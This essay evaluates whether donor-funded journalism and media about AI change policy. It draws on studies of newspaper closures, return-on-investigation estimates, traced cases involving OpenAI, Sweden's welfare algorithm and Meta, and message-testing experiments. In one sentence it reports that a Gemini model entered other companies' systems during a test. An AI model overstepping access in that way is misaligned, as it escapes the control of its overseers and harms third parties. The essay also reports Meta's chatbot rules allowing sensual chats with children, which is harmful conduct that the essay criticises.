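Towns borrow by selling bonds, and lenders want higher interest from a town they think is badly run. *Financing dies in darkness* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) studied 204 newspaper closures in American counties between 1996 and 2015. From three years after a closure, interest on new local bonds was 5.5 basis points (0.055 percentage points) higher than it would otherwise have been. The paper's best-known figure, an extra $650,000 per bond issue, is based on a rise of ten basis points on $65 million over ten years. That rise is close to the paper's result for riskier bonds that depend on income from a single project. At 5.5 basis points, the extra cost is about $360,000.

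Borrowing costs rose by 7.3 basis points more in counties where a newspaper closed than in neighbouring counties of similar population that had their own paper. The researchers made this comparison because towns in decline might lose their newspapers and pay more to borrow for the same reason. As a second test, they used the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers. Its arrival made a closure about ten percentage points more likely, and closures linked to it raised interest rates by four to six basis points. This test is imperfect because Craigslist also helps people find jobs and flats, which could affect a town's finances directly.

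Local government seems to have become more expensive after newspaper closures, with the wage bill in the median county rising by about $1.4 million. Gao and colleagues cite Bell, California, a town of about 37,000 people whose local paper shut in the late 1990s. In 2010 the *Los Angeles Times* revealed that the town manager was earning $787,637 a year. Within two months, prosecutors had charged eight officials with stealing $5.5 million. The manager's pay had been rising since 1993, though, so the closure can't explain all of the increase.

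Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, asked whether companies also behave worse when a newspaper closes. They used records of 26,450 violations of federal rules, from pollution to unsafe workplaces, at 10,647 sites belonging to 1,383 listed companies. They compared the change in violations at sites that lost a newspaper with the change at other sites, including those of the same companies. In the three years after a closure, violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent.

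So companies broke the rules only slightly more often, but paid much more in penalties. According to Talking Biz News, Heese's explanation is that a company can pay a fine without hurting its reputation if no local paper draws attention to it. The main weakness is that the records contain only violations that an agency detected and punished. If newspapers help agencies find violations, closures would hide some of them, and the true increase would be larger. But penalties also depend on how tough an agency decides to be. These problems matter less because Heese and colleagues also found an increase in toxic releases, many of which are legal and lead to no penalty.

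Both teams found that the effect depended on how many newspapers were left. Violations rose mainly in counties that had only one paper to begin with. Borrowing costs rose by 10.3 basis points in counties with few papers but did not rise significantly in counties with more.

Neither study can isolate the effect of investigative reporting, because a closure also removes the council reporter, the letters page and the court notices. The bond study also counted some cutbacks as closures. Of the 296 dailies that dropped out of its data, 152 had cut back to fewer than four days a week without shutting, although excluding those 152 made no significant difference to the results.

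### An experiment with real news outlets

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to join a randomised experiment. Groups of outlets wrote and published articles on subjects the researchers had approved, on randomly chosen dates. King (2019), in a lecture on the project, explained that such experiments are rare because outlets compete for readers and a single story may reach everybody, leaving no unexposed group for comparison. Randomising dates avoids the second problem because researchers can compare the same country in weeks with and without the articles, and other news is equally likely to fall in either kind of week.

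The articles added 13,166 Twitter posts about the policy area over the week. This equals 62.7 percent of a normal day's volume, or an increase of about 9 percent when spread over seven days. That is a large increase for a handful of small outlets, and it was similar across different groups of people.

We can be more confident about cause and effect in this study than in any of the others, but the researchers measured Twitter posts rather than decisions. People who post about politics on Twitter are an unusual minority, and an increase in their posts may have no effect on Congress. The outlets also volunteered and published as a group, and a funder who pays for one article can't count on other outlets joining in.

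A funder of AI journalism could copy the design. Ten newsrooms with finished stories that weren't urgent could agree to publish them on randomly chosen dates, and researchers could count mentions of the subject in hearings and official letters as well as on social media. A funder that paid for 50 such stories would learn much more from this experiment than from their page views.

### What a single investigation is worth

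The economist James Hamilton has tried to put a dollar value on particular investigations. In an article for Nieman Reports, he examines the *Washington Post*'s series on shootings by police in Washington, D.C. At least nine people worked on the series for about eight months, and he estimates that it cost $487,000. The police chief then tightened the rules on firing at people in cars and ordered 100,000 more hours of training. Police shootings killed 12 people in 1998 and four in 1999, the year after the series.

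American regulators value a life saved at $9.2 million, so eight fewer deaths are worth $73.6 million. Hamilton subtracts $4.195 million for the training, which leaves $69.4 million, and divides by the cost of the reporting:

(8 × $9.2 million − $4.195 million) ÷ $487,000 ≈ 143

Each dollar spent on reporting therefore brought society about $143 in the first year. By the same method, he calculated a return of $287 per dollar for the *News and Observer*'s probation series.

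This assumes that without the *Post*, the police would have changed nothing that year. If there was instead an even chance that they would have made the same changes anyway, perhaps because of lawsuits, the expected benefit of the series would be half of $69.4 million, or $34.7 million. The reporting would still cost the same, so the return would fall to $71 per dollar.

The eight deaths are also uncertain. Reporters look for unusually bad figures, and unusually bad figures often improve by themselves. If deaths would have fallen by four regardless, the return is $67 even if the series caused every policy change. (Only one person died in 2000, however, which suggests the improvement was real.)

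| Assumption | Net benefit due to the series | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| The series caused everything | $69.4 million | $143 |
| Even chance of the same changes anyway | $34.7 million | $71 |
| Four fewer deaths regardless | $32.6 million | $67 |
| Both of the last two | $16.3 million | $33 |

All these returns are high, but Hamilton chose cases where the reporting had an effect, and a donor also has to pay for investigations that fail. He also studied 12,000 entries for an investigative reporting prize, and told *Columbia Journalism Review* that nearly 15 percent prompted investigations by others but only slightly more than 1 percent led to new laws. If a donor funds 100 investigations at $487,000 each, and one is as successful as the *Post*'s while the other 99 achieve nothing, the return is $1.43 per dollar. If there was also an even chance that the successful investigation's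 results would have happened anyway, the expected return falls to 71 cents per dollar, which is less than the donor spent.

That is too pessimistic, because a resignation or a corrected policy can be valuable without a new law. The best reporters also succeed more often. Pat Stith produced more than 300 investigations over nearly 36 years in North Carolina, and about a tenth led to new laws. Ten successes in 100 would return $14 per dollar, or $7 with the even chance. But newspapers presumably enter their best work for prizes, so an ordinary investigation may well achieve less than an ordinary entry. The return depends far more on how often investigations succeed than on how large the successes are.

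### What carries over to AI

The finding about the number of newspapers weakens the case for some AI grants. Reporters at many outlets already cover the largest AI companies, so funding one more at Bloomberg is more like adding a county's fourth newspaper than its first. A grant should add more when it funds reporting on something no one else covers, such as a committee that is rewriting a state's AI bill. A company's unpublished safety tests may be another such subject, since a company can keep its tests secret even if a hundred reporters write about it. That secrecy makes an investigation slower and more likely to fail, but if it succeeds, officials probably couldn't have learned the same thing from someone else.

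AI companies also operate in places where no regulator can punish them. In Heese's data, every violation broke an existing rule and an agency penalised it. If no law requires a company to test its model, a reporter who discovers that it skipped the test has not uncovered a violation.

Heese and colleagues describe two older studies that suggest what publicity can do when the law is weak or doesn't forbid the conduct. One found that Russian companies improved their governance after critical coverage in the British and American press, which put pressure on both the companies and Russian regulators. The other found that American companies didn't change executive pay in response to press coverage. Releasing an AI model early is more like high executive pay, because it may be legal and the people who decide on it expect to gain. The Russian case is more encouraging for reporters whose readers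 include the investors, customers and future employees a company needs.

Disaster relief is also unusually easy to change. An ambassador could declare a disaster alone, the first payment was at most $25,000 for almost the whole period, and hardly anyone lobbies against helping flood victims. A law on AI needs a majority and has well-paid opponents, so the 68 percent from the disaster study is a poor forecast for AI legislation, and even the 16-point ceiling for the average disaster is probably too high.

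News coverage also depends on the kind of harm. For a food shortage to have the same chance of television coverage as a volcanic eruption, it had to kill nearly 39,000 times as many people. Fetzer and Garg (2025) also found that earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got far more attention than floods and droughts in 135 million articles from 123 countries. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself would probably get more coverage than a gradual loss of human control over AI systems, which many experts don't expect to happen. Donors can pay reporters to write about loss of control, but they can't make editors at other outlets pick up the story.

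Hamilton could count deaths before and after the *Post*'s series. Nobody can count deaths from a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so any return calculated for an investigation of catastrophic risk will mostly reflect someone's guess about the danger. The evidence therefore applies best to stories about things a company has already done, such as concealing an accident or breaking a promise, because readers and officials can check them. It is of very little use for judging stories that report experts' forecasts.

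The small number of AI companies makes the effect of coverage harder to measure. Heese could detect a 1.1 percent change with 10,647 sites, and nobody could do that with a dozen companies. But the small number also makes each story matter more, because one company's decision to test its models properly affects everyone who uses them. The increase in violations was concentrated among the more visible companies, and OpenAI is one of the most visible. Hamilton also told ProMarket that information doesn't have to reach everybody to have an impact.

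Coverage could matter most when legislators are undecided, as it did for disasters that were borderline cases for relief. If so, it would be better to have a reporter ready when a bill is a few votes short than to spread stories evenly through the year. But a long investigation takes six months or more, and a donor choosing grants in January can't know which bills will be close in August.

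## Traced cases: what followed investigations of AI companies

There are too few large AI companies for statistical studies like these, so researchers have to trace what followed individual investigations and ask what else might have caused it.

### OpenAI's exit contracts

Vox (May 17, 2024) reported that OpenAI was making departing employees promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, sometimes worth millions of dollars. Employees also had to keep the agreement itself secret (IT Brew, *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs*, 2024).

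The reporter, Kelsey Piper, wrote for Future Perfect, a section of Vox that started in 2018 with $380,000 from the Rockefeller Foundation, according to Nieman Lab. EA Forum's *Future Perfect* lists the section's major donors only up to 2023, so it is unclear whether anyone was subsidising it when the OpenAI story came out. Vox is a commercial outlet that also takes grants, and its *Ethics and Guidelines* (2026) says they don't affect its editorial independence. The 2018 grant may have mattered more than any later one, because Piper was on the team it launched and people who leak hundreds of pages of documents tend to pick a reporter who already knows the subject. But this is a guess, and the same people might otherwise have gone to another outlet.

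Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after the story. He said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and never would, and that he hadn't known about the clause. On Wednesday, May 22, Piper published a second story in Vox, *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024). It included company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI almost unlimited power to take the shares back. OpenAI then told Vox that it would drop the promise of silence from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it, unless the promise was mutual. On Thursday, six days after the first story, OpenAI sent former employees a memo about their shares, according to CNBC, which saw the memo. It also confirmed to reporters that it was releasing most former employees from the promise (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers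 From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024)).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier. If that is true, the company might have quietly dropped the clause that summer anyway. But it had used the clause since 2019, and in the spring of 2024 its representatives were still giving departing employees seven days to sign. In 2023 the American labour board had severely restricted non-disparagement promises in severance agreements, though not for supervisors, with no visible effect on OpenAI's paperwork.

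OpenAI's staff also put pressure on the company, questioning Altman and other executives about the contract at a meeting on May 22 (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024)). Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* also describes a public backlash and the resignation of Jan Leike, a senior researcher who said safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Leike's departure embarrassed OpenAI independently of the contracts, but most of the anger about the contracts was a reaction to Piper's first story, so it was part of that story's effect rather than a separate cause.

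The best evidence for Vox's influence is that OpenAI conceded more as Vox reported more. OpenAI responded to the first story with an apology and a promise about shares, and to the second, which included the signatures, by releasing people from their agreements. Because a written release binds the company, this is a governance outcome by a strict standard. It is less certain that everyone benefited. A sceptic quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the company never said "all", and that anyone it had left out would still be unable to complain.

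When Vox published its story, California legislators were already considering whistleblower protections for AI workers in a bill called SB 1047. In September 2025 the governor signed a later bill, SB 53, which protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. The story can't have given legislators the idea, although it may have made the idea easier to defend. The case that it influenced the law would be stronger if a committee report or a drafter's testimony mentioned OpenAI's contracts.

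### Sweden's benefit-fraud algorithm

From 2013, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning system to decide which parents to investigate for fraud when they claimed money for staying home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch nonprofit newsroom funded mainly by grants, asked for information about the agency's algorithms in October 2021. It made dozens of requests over three years, and the agency refused nearly all of them. One senior official, forgetting that a reporter was copied into the email, wrote "let's hope we are done with him!" Lighthouse went to court twice.

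The reporters eventually obtained data on more than 6,000 people whom the system had flagged in 2017. On November 27, 2024, Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the commercial newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* revealed that the system flagged women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without degrees too often. Innocent members of these groups were also more likely to come under suspicion.

Almost seven months later, on June 19, 2025, the Swedish privacy regulator, IMY, opened an inquiry. Researchers who trace cases rarely find a link as direct as the one in IMY's letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025). The letter's explanation of why IMY is examining the agency begins with the Lighthouse article, which IMY attached.

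The agency replied on September 5 that it had stopped using the system a little over a month earlier, which was about six weeks after the regulator's letter. The regulator closed the case in November because there was nothing left to examine (IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025)).

It is harder to say why the agency switched the system off. A spokesperson said in Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* that the agency wanted to check the system against the European Union's new AI rules, and that it was now getting absence data directly from employers, which it expected to be fairly accurate. Either reason could be true. Amnesty International had also demanded an immediate shutdown on the day of publication (Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024)), though it was responding to the same investigation.

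The earlier history makes the agency's explanation look incomplete. A government committee warned about its profiling of citizens in 2016. In 2018, an official watchdog analysed the same data that Lighthouse later obtained and concluded that the system didn't treat applicants equally. The agency rejected that finding and kept using the system for seven more years, although its own data protection officer questioned the system's legality in 2020. The system was switched off within weeks after the newspapers published and a regulator with the power to fine the agency wrote to it. The European rules may have added to the pressure that summer, since they had been in force since August 2024 but were taking effect in stages.

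The reporting almost certainly caused the inquiry, and the inquiry probably made the shutdown happen sooner. The regulator never ruled on whether such a system is legal, so another agency with a similar algorithm has no decision to take into account. The inquiry also covered only one benefit.

### Meta's chatbot rules

The next case involved no donor. Reuters, which sells news to other outlets and to financial firms, obtained more than 200 pages of Meta's rules for its chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to help a user argue that black people are less intelligent than white people.

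Meta deleted the passages about flirting with children from its guidelines earlier in August 2025, after Reuters asked about them but before Reuters published its story on August 14. A Meta spokesman confirmed this, according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the version of the story carried by Global News. When Reuters won a Pulitzer Prize for the series the following May, Ax (2026) wrote in Reuters' own account, *Reuters wins beat reporting Pulitzer for Meta investigations*, that Meta revised its guidelines in response to the outcry, but Meta had removed these passages before there was any outcry. Reuters deserves the credit either way, but anyone who measured the effect from the day of publication would have missed the deletion, because it followed a reporter's questions.

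Two Republican senators called for a congressional investigation the day the story came out (Godoy (2025), in *US senators call for Meta probe after Reuters report on its AI*). One of them, Josh Hawley, opened an inquiry in his subcommittee on August 15 (Senator Hawley's office (2025), in *‘Kids Deserve Protection’*). PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures* reports that Brazil, also on August 15, gave Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas, and that the Texas attorney general began investigating Meta and Character.AI on August 18. On August 25, 44 attorneys general wrote to the main AI companies. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) describes their letter as a response to the revelations about Meta.

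A Senate letter of August 19 cites the Reuters stories in its footnotes (Senator Schatz's office, 2025), and 404 Media noted that the attorneys general drew on the *Wall Street Journal* as well as Reuters. But several officials were already worried about the subject, and the Reuters reporting gave them evidence and an occasion to act. Senator Edward Markey had written to Mark Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023 (Senator Markey's office), and Senator Marsha Blackburn used the reporting to argue for a child-safety bill that had passed the Senate in 2024 and failed in the House.

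Meta's concessions were narrower than OpenAI's. It deleted some sentences from an internal document that it can rewrite at any time, and it refused to show Reuters the new version. It had not changed other passages Reuters had asked about when Reuters published the story. It also admitted enforcing its rules inconsistently. The inquiries were official decisions, and Reuters can fairly claim to have prompted several, but an inquiry can end without a finding, as the one in Sweden did.

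### Stories that changed little or nothing

The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with teenagers, and *Fast Company* had found that some of Meta's sexually suggestive bots resembled children. When Reuters obtained Meta's rules for the bots, they still allowed flirting with children. A company can dismiss reports of what its bots did as a malfunction, but Reuters had a document showing that senior staff had approved the behavior. In both the OpenAI and the Meta case, the company acted when a reporter had the company's own documents, which may be the most practical lesson for anyone funding investigations of AI companies.

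Of the investigations Tarbell helped fund, NBC's story about OpenAI's subpoenas is the easiest to trace because the dispute over its funding drew much attention. The story mattered because a company that uses a lawsuit to demand documents from its critics may scare off other critics. But when Tani looked into it seven weeks later, he reported no withdrawn subpoena, court ruling, new rule or other consequence beyond that dispute.

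NBC's story about OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits wasn't a bad one, but a funder who asked beforehand which decision it could change, and who would make it, might have found none. A judge decides whether a subpoena is too broad under the rules of procedure, and news coverage isn't supposed to affect the ruling. The nonprofits already knew about the subpoenas and could publicise them without NBC. OpenAI may have sent fewer subpoenas afterwards than it otherwise would have, but nobody outside the company can check.

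In March 2023, Lighthouse Reports (2023) and the magazine *WIRED* published an investigation of an algorithm that Rotterdam had used to look for welfare fraud. They had obtained the algorithm, the data behind it and the handbook of the people who ran it, and they found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, said it was essentially guessing at random. Rotterdam had already stopped using the system in 2021, according to WIRED's *I Am Not a Number* (2023), so the investigation was not the reason the city dropped it. The investigation did give Lighthouse experience it could use in Sweden, where it asked for the same kinds of technical documents it had received in the Netherlands, France and Spain.

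### Who broke the big stories of 2026

In 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that one of Google's Gemini models had entered other companies' systems during a test, and that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been preparing to release. Reuters won the Pulitzer for beat reporting for its series on Meta. Both the *Journal* and Reuters are commercial newsrooms. The NBC story, the best-known one connected to Tarbell, had far smaller consequences than the Meta series.

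These stories are strong evidence against any claim by donors that markets won't pay anyone to investigate the largest AI companies. They also fit the economics of news, because the *Journal*'s readers include AI companies' investors, customers and competitors who will pay to hear first about a shelved model.

Markets support reporting on some slower subjects as well as crises at famous companies, so donors would be only partly right to reply that markets neglect the slower ones. Axios' *Who won the 2026 Pulitzer awards for journalism* (2026) reports that the *San Francisco Chronicle* won a Pulitzer for showing how insurers used algorithmic tools to undervalue homes that Californians had lost to fire. Bloomberg received an honourable mention in a data journalism contest for a series on how AI affects electricity bills, power quality and water supplies (IRE, an association of investigative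 reporters). Neither subject is quick or easy to cover, but both concern things that readers already pay for, and people who have lost homes to fire have a strong reason to read about insurers.

The Swedish investigation had no such audience. It helped parents on low incomes, most of whom didn't know that an algorithm had singled them out. A reporter who spends even a quarter of her time on a subject for three years uses nine months' salary and may have nothing to print at the end. *Svenska Dagbladet* worked on the analysis and was willing to publish the results, but it is much less clear that a commercial paper would have paid for three years of refused requests on its own. It seems sensible for donors to pay for the slow part and for a newspaper to bring the readers. Lighthouse and *WIRED* did something similar in Rotterdam.

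The claim of market failure therefore holds only in a narrower form, and some of Tarbell's priorities fit it better than others. Its June 2026 call for proposals listed six subjects, according to Roush. The first was accountability reporting on the leading AI companies, which is where the *Journal* and Reuters are strongest. Another was AI in governments and militaries. A public agency has no investors who would pay for news about it, and a military can keep a reporter waiting at least as long as the Swedes did, so a grant there seems more likely to produce reporting that the market would not have paid for.

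This comparison is weak because it counts only published stories, while the argument for donor funding is about the stories that go unpublished. A list of scoops can't show, for example, how many state agencies use an algorithm that no reporter has asked about. It is also unfair to compare the whole staff of the *Journal* with a few dozen people at the start of their careers. Tani, who has doubts about the fellowships, still credits the fellows with "legitimately newsworthy scoops". A better test would count the AI stories that legislators and regulators cited over a year, group them by who funded them, and divide each count by what that group of newsrooms spent.

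### What impact reports leave out

Newsrooms that depend on donations have to persuade donors that their work matters, and many publish impact reports to do so. ProPublica, for example, describes its mission as using journalism "to spur reform" (ProPublica's *Annual Report 2025* (2026)), so it has good reason to mention reforms that follow its reporting.

The Center for Investigative Reporting's *Fall 2025 Impact Report* (2025) is a typical example. After one story about health systems, three senators introduced a bill to protect them from predatory property deals. After another, about cancelled grants, a member of Congress cited the story while questioning the labour secretary at a hearing, and the department quietly put the grants back up two months later. All of this may be true, and the citation makes the second example rather good evidence. But neither example shows how often the center's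 other stories had no effect. The American Journalism Project is open about selecting its examples, which it introduces as "just a few real stories" (American Journalism Project's *Our impact*).

Hand-picked examples can make useless work look effective. Imagine a foundation pays for 40 investigations of AI, and none has any effect. Legislators introduce many bills on AI, so suppose one in ten of the 40 topics gets a bill within a year anyway. The foundation can then report four investigations that "led to" legislation. Each bill did follow the story, and its sponsor may even have cited the article. To see that the money achieved nothing, readers would need to know about the other 36 investigations and roughly how many bills to expect without any reporting.

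Successes can be overreported even when funders are honest. A bill that follows an investigation is easy to document because it has a date, a number and a senator grateful for the coverage. When a company ignores a story, there is no event to record. Someone has to check a year later whether anything changed, and usually neither the newsroom nor the funder has anyone whose job that is. Grantees who volunteer a failure also risk losing the next grant to those who don't, and the staff who chose the grant often help write the report on it.

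A count of every story includes the failures that a handful of success stories leaves out, but it doesn't identify which stories failed. For example, *2026 Impact Report* (Siemaszko, 2026) records that 33 newsrooms supported by a New Jersey fund produced 9,576 original pieces in 11 months.

The famous cases are also a biased sample. People know about OpenAI's exit contracts and Sweden's algorithm because something happened afterwards, so a donor can infer very little from the success rate of well-known investigations about the next one they might fund. Hamilton's finding that slightly more than 1 percent of prize entries led to new laws is a much better starting point, because he also counted the entries that didn't.

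A funder could collect figures like his at fairly low cost. Before publication, each newsroom would write down which decision its story might change, who would make it, and how likely that person was to make it without the story. Somebody who hadn't chosen the grant would then check every story on fixed dates and publish all the results. The choice of dates would affect those results. A reviewer checking six months after Lighthouse published would have recorded its investigation as a failure, because the Swedish privacy regulator hadn't yet written its letter, but a year after publication the algorithm was no longer in use. Tarbell could start with the newsrooms it chooses after its December deadline, before any of them knows how its story will turn out.

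## Controlled tests of messages, films and videos about AI risk

Most films, videos and books about AI risk have to work by changing what people think, whereas an investigation can give a regulator a document to act on. Researchers can use randomised experiments to test whether these films, videos and books change people's views.

### What donors buy, and what sells anyway

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave $1 million to HITRECORD, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company. Gordon-Levitt has signed a petition to stop the development of superintelligence until proper safeguards exist, according to TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development*. The institute was therefore backing someone who agreed with it and whom millions of filmgoers recognise. But given his opinions and his own media company, he might have made something about AI without the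 grant.

The Future of Life Institute also supports less famous people through its *Digital Media Accelerator*. The programme's page invites applications from creators who already have a following, for work such as YouTube explainers, daily AI news on TikTok or a podcast series. Creators must tell their audience who is funding them. In September 2026 the institute said it would prioritise content about the industry's "race-to-replace", harmful incidents and loss of control.

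Other grants go towards fiction and entertainment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) page describes a $250,000 grant meant to engage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media. The Future of Life Institute (2023) also helped launch a competition for television scripts set in a good future, so not all of the work it supports is frightening.

Some of this material brings in revenue. The podcast *Cognitive Revolution* cost about $750,000 over two years, including its host's time, and took in about $500,000, mostly from sponsors. The channel Rational Animations has spent almost $4.4 million in grants on animated films. Donors fund MIRI, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, but a commercial publisher sells their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

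80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, spent $126,000 on a video for its new channel, AI in Context. By one calculation the channel got 36 views per dollar, or about 4.5 million in all. A YouTube creator estimates that a sponsor would pay $30,000 to $70,000 for a video with a million views, so sponsorship could in principle have covered this video's cost. But no sponsor would have promised that much to a channel with no track record. A grant probably adds most to a channel's first few videos, and much less once sponsors can see that people watch.

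### What five headlines can change

Critics often say that warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read the headlines and openings of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

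Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. On a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised the rating for existential risks by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a single point. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

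Worry about present harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised it by 0.18 points. The only result that favours the critics came from the second, in which readers of those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi then repeated the question with 4,800 people and found no drop. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

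So the critics are probably wrong about readers, who can worry about two things at once, but they could still be right about newsrooms and legislatures. Stories compete for time on the news, as the disaster-relief research showed, and a committee can hold only so many hearings. Surveys of individuals can't measure this competition.

In some of the experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people about AI policies and asked them to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development. Their article reports results only for beliefs about what AI might do and how much it would matter. A donor can cite it as evidence that headlines change beliefs a little, but not that they increase support for a law or lead people to sign a petition.

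### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked more directly about action. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. In October 2025 the team tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

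This method, called maximum difference scaling, ranks messages well because it forces people to choose between them. But it has no control group, so it can't show that the top-ranked message has any effect. Suppose the jobs message would lead three people in a thousand to contact their representative, and the extinction message one in a thousand. The ranking would look much the same if the figures were 300 and 100 in a thousand. Respondents were also predicting what would move them, which people are not especially good at.

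Each theme was also judged on only three messages, so a single message could shift its score considerably. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one line about an AI therapist. Without that line, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. In focus groups, people who were anxious about their jobs rarely connected this anxiety with politics and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

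A harder problem for donors who mainly fear extinction is that a campaign they fund could succeed with popular messages about jobs and children but lead to a law they didn't much want. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that worry about jobs and children will create demand for measures against AI risks in general, but their test doesn't show this. Someone who fears for her job may want better unemployment insurance, and a parent may want age checks on chatbots. Neither measure would prevent a company from building a system it can't control.

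Longer, more serious discussions of AI risk may change people's views more than headlines do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. Listeners' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less. Afterwards, 96 percent of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

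A rise of 20 points in one evening is very large, but these people had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and they started at 50 percent. The organisers surveyed them while the speaker's arguments were still fresh, and nobody surveyed a similar audience that had listened to something else. Judging from the statistics, fewer than 100 people answered. A random sample of Americans would probably react less strongly.

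### How long the effect lasts

Changing people's minds is of little use to a donor if the effect fades before a legislature votes. The best evidence on how long persuasion lasts comes from election advertising. In 2006 a campaign for governor of Texas let the political scientists Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw randomise when and how heavily about $2 million of advertising ran in different areas. They interviewed about 1,000 voters a day. The television advertisements strongly affected which candidate voters preferred, but the effect faded quickly.

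A documentary about AI is longer and less familiar than an advertisement for a politician, so its effect may last longer. Hoes and Gilardi questioned people only once, so they couldn't measure how long the effect lasted. If the effect of a video halved every week, a 12-point rise in support for a testing law would fall below one point after four weeks. In that case, a donor would do better to release the video just before a vote than to spend the same money a year earlier.

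The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that promotes awareness of AI risk, claims more lasting results. Its founder reports an average "persistent conversion rate" of 22 percent, the share of people who changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing an article or video. He estimates about 1.8 million conversions in total, which implies an audience of roughly 8 million. He concedes that his audience figures, which rely mostly on newspapers' circulation, may be too high. People who buy a newspaper skip most of it, whereas survey participants have a reason to read what researchers give them. If only a quarter of the 8 million read the articles, the total falls to 450,000 at the same conversion rate.

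### The price of a minute

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to work out which video makers give donors the most for their money. Marcus Abramovitch is the regrantor who gave to Tarbell, and Austin Chen works at Manifund, which has funded several such projects. Their formula is:

Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

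Qa is audience quality, where 1 is a person picked at random from the world. Qf is how well the video gets an important message across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an established maker of AI safety videos. Qm measures, from −1 to 1, how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear. Dividing the total by the cost, including the value of unpaid work, gives quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

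For example, Abramovitch guessed that ten years of Miles's work had cost $1 million and estimated that people had watched it for 31.6 million minutes, or about 32 minutes per dollar. Miles's audience got a weight of 12 and the other two weights were 1, so each dollar bought about 379 adjusted minutes.

Miles then gave better figures in the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of the estimate. People had watched his channel for 46.4 million minutes, and he estimated another 97.3 million for his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computing channel. He also thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants.

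| Assumptions | Minutes per dollar | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 32 | 379 |
| Miles's own viewing figures, $1 million cost | 46 | 557 |
| The same, plus Computerphile | 144 | 1,724 |
| The same, plus Computerphile, $300,000 cost | 479 | 5,747 |

The last figure is 15 times the first, with the quality weights unchanged. It is probably too generous. Chen replied that the $1 million was supposed to include the value of Miles's time, and donors to Miles didn't pay for Computerphile, which had its own audience. But Miles's appearances on Computerphile brought viewers to his channel, so excluding them entirely would also be unfair.

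The results depend just as much on the weights. Michael Trazzi, who makes and posts interview clips on TikTok, pointed out that the estimate had his viewing time wrong by a factor of ten. The correct figure was about 160 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch gave the clips a combined weight of 0.1, which reduces that to 16 adjusted minutes, while Trazzi thought the weight should be about 1, which leaves it at 160. Abramovitch and Chen say that good channels get 150 to 300, so the clips are poor value under Abramovitch's weight and respectable value under Trazzi's.

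Another commenter ranked ten channels by views per dollar, without quality weights. Trazzi's clips came first and Miles came seventh. When the commenter combined views and minutes using a geometric mean, AI in Context came first and Trazzi dropped to fifth. *Doom Debates* came last both times. Its host objected that a ranking based on current figures misses most of the show's value, which lies in the chance that it becomes much bigger.

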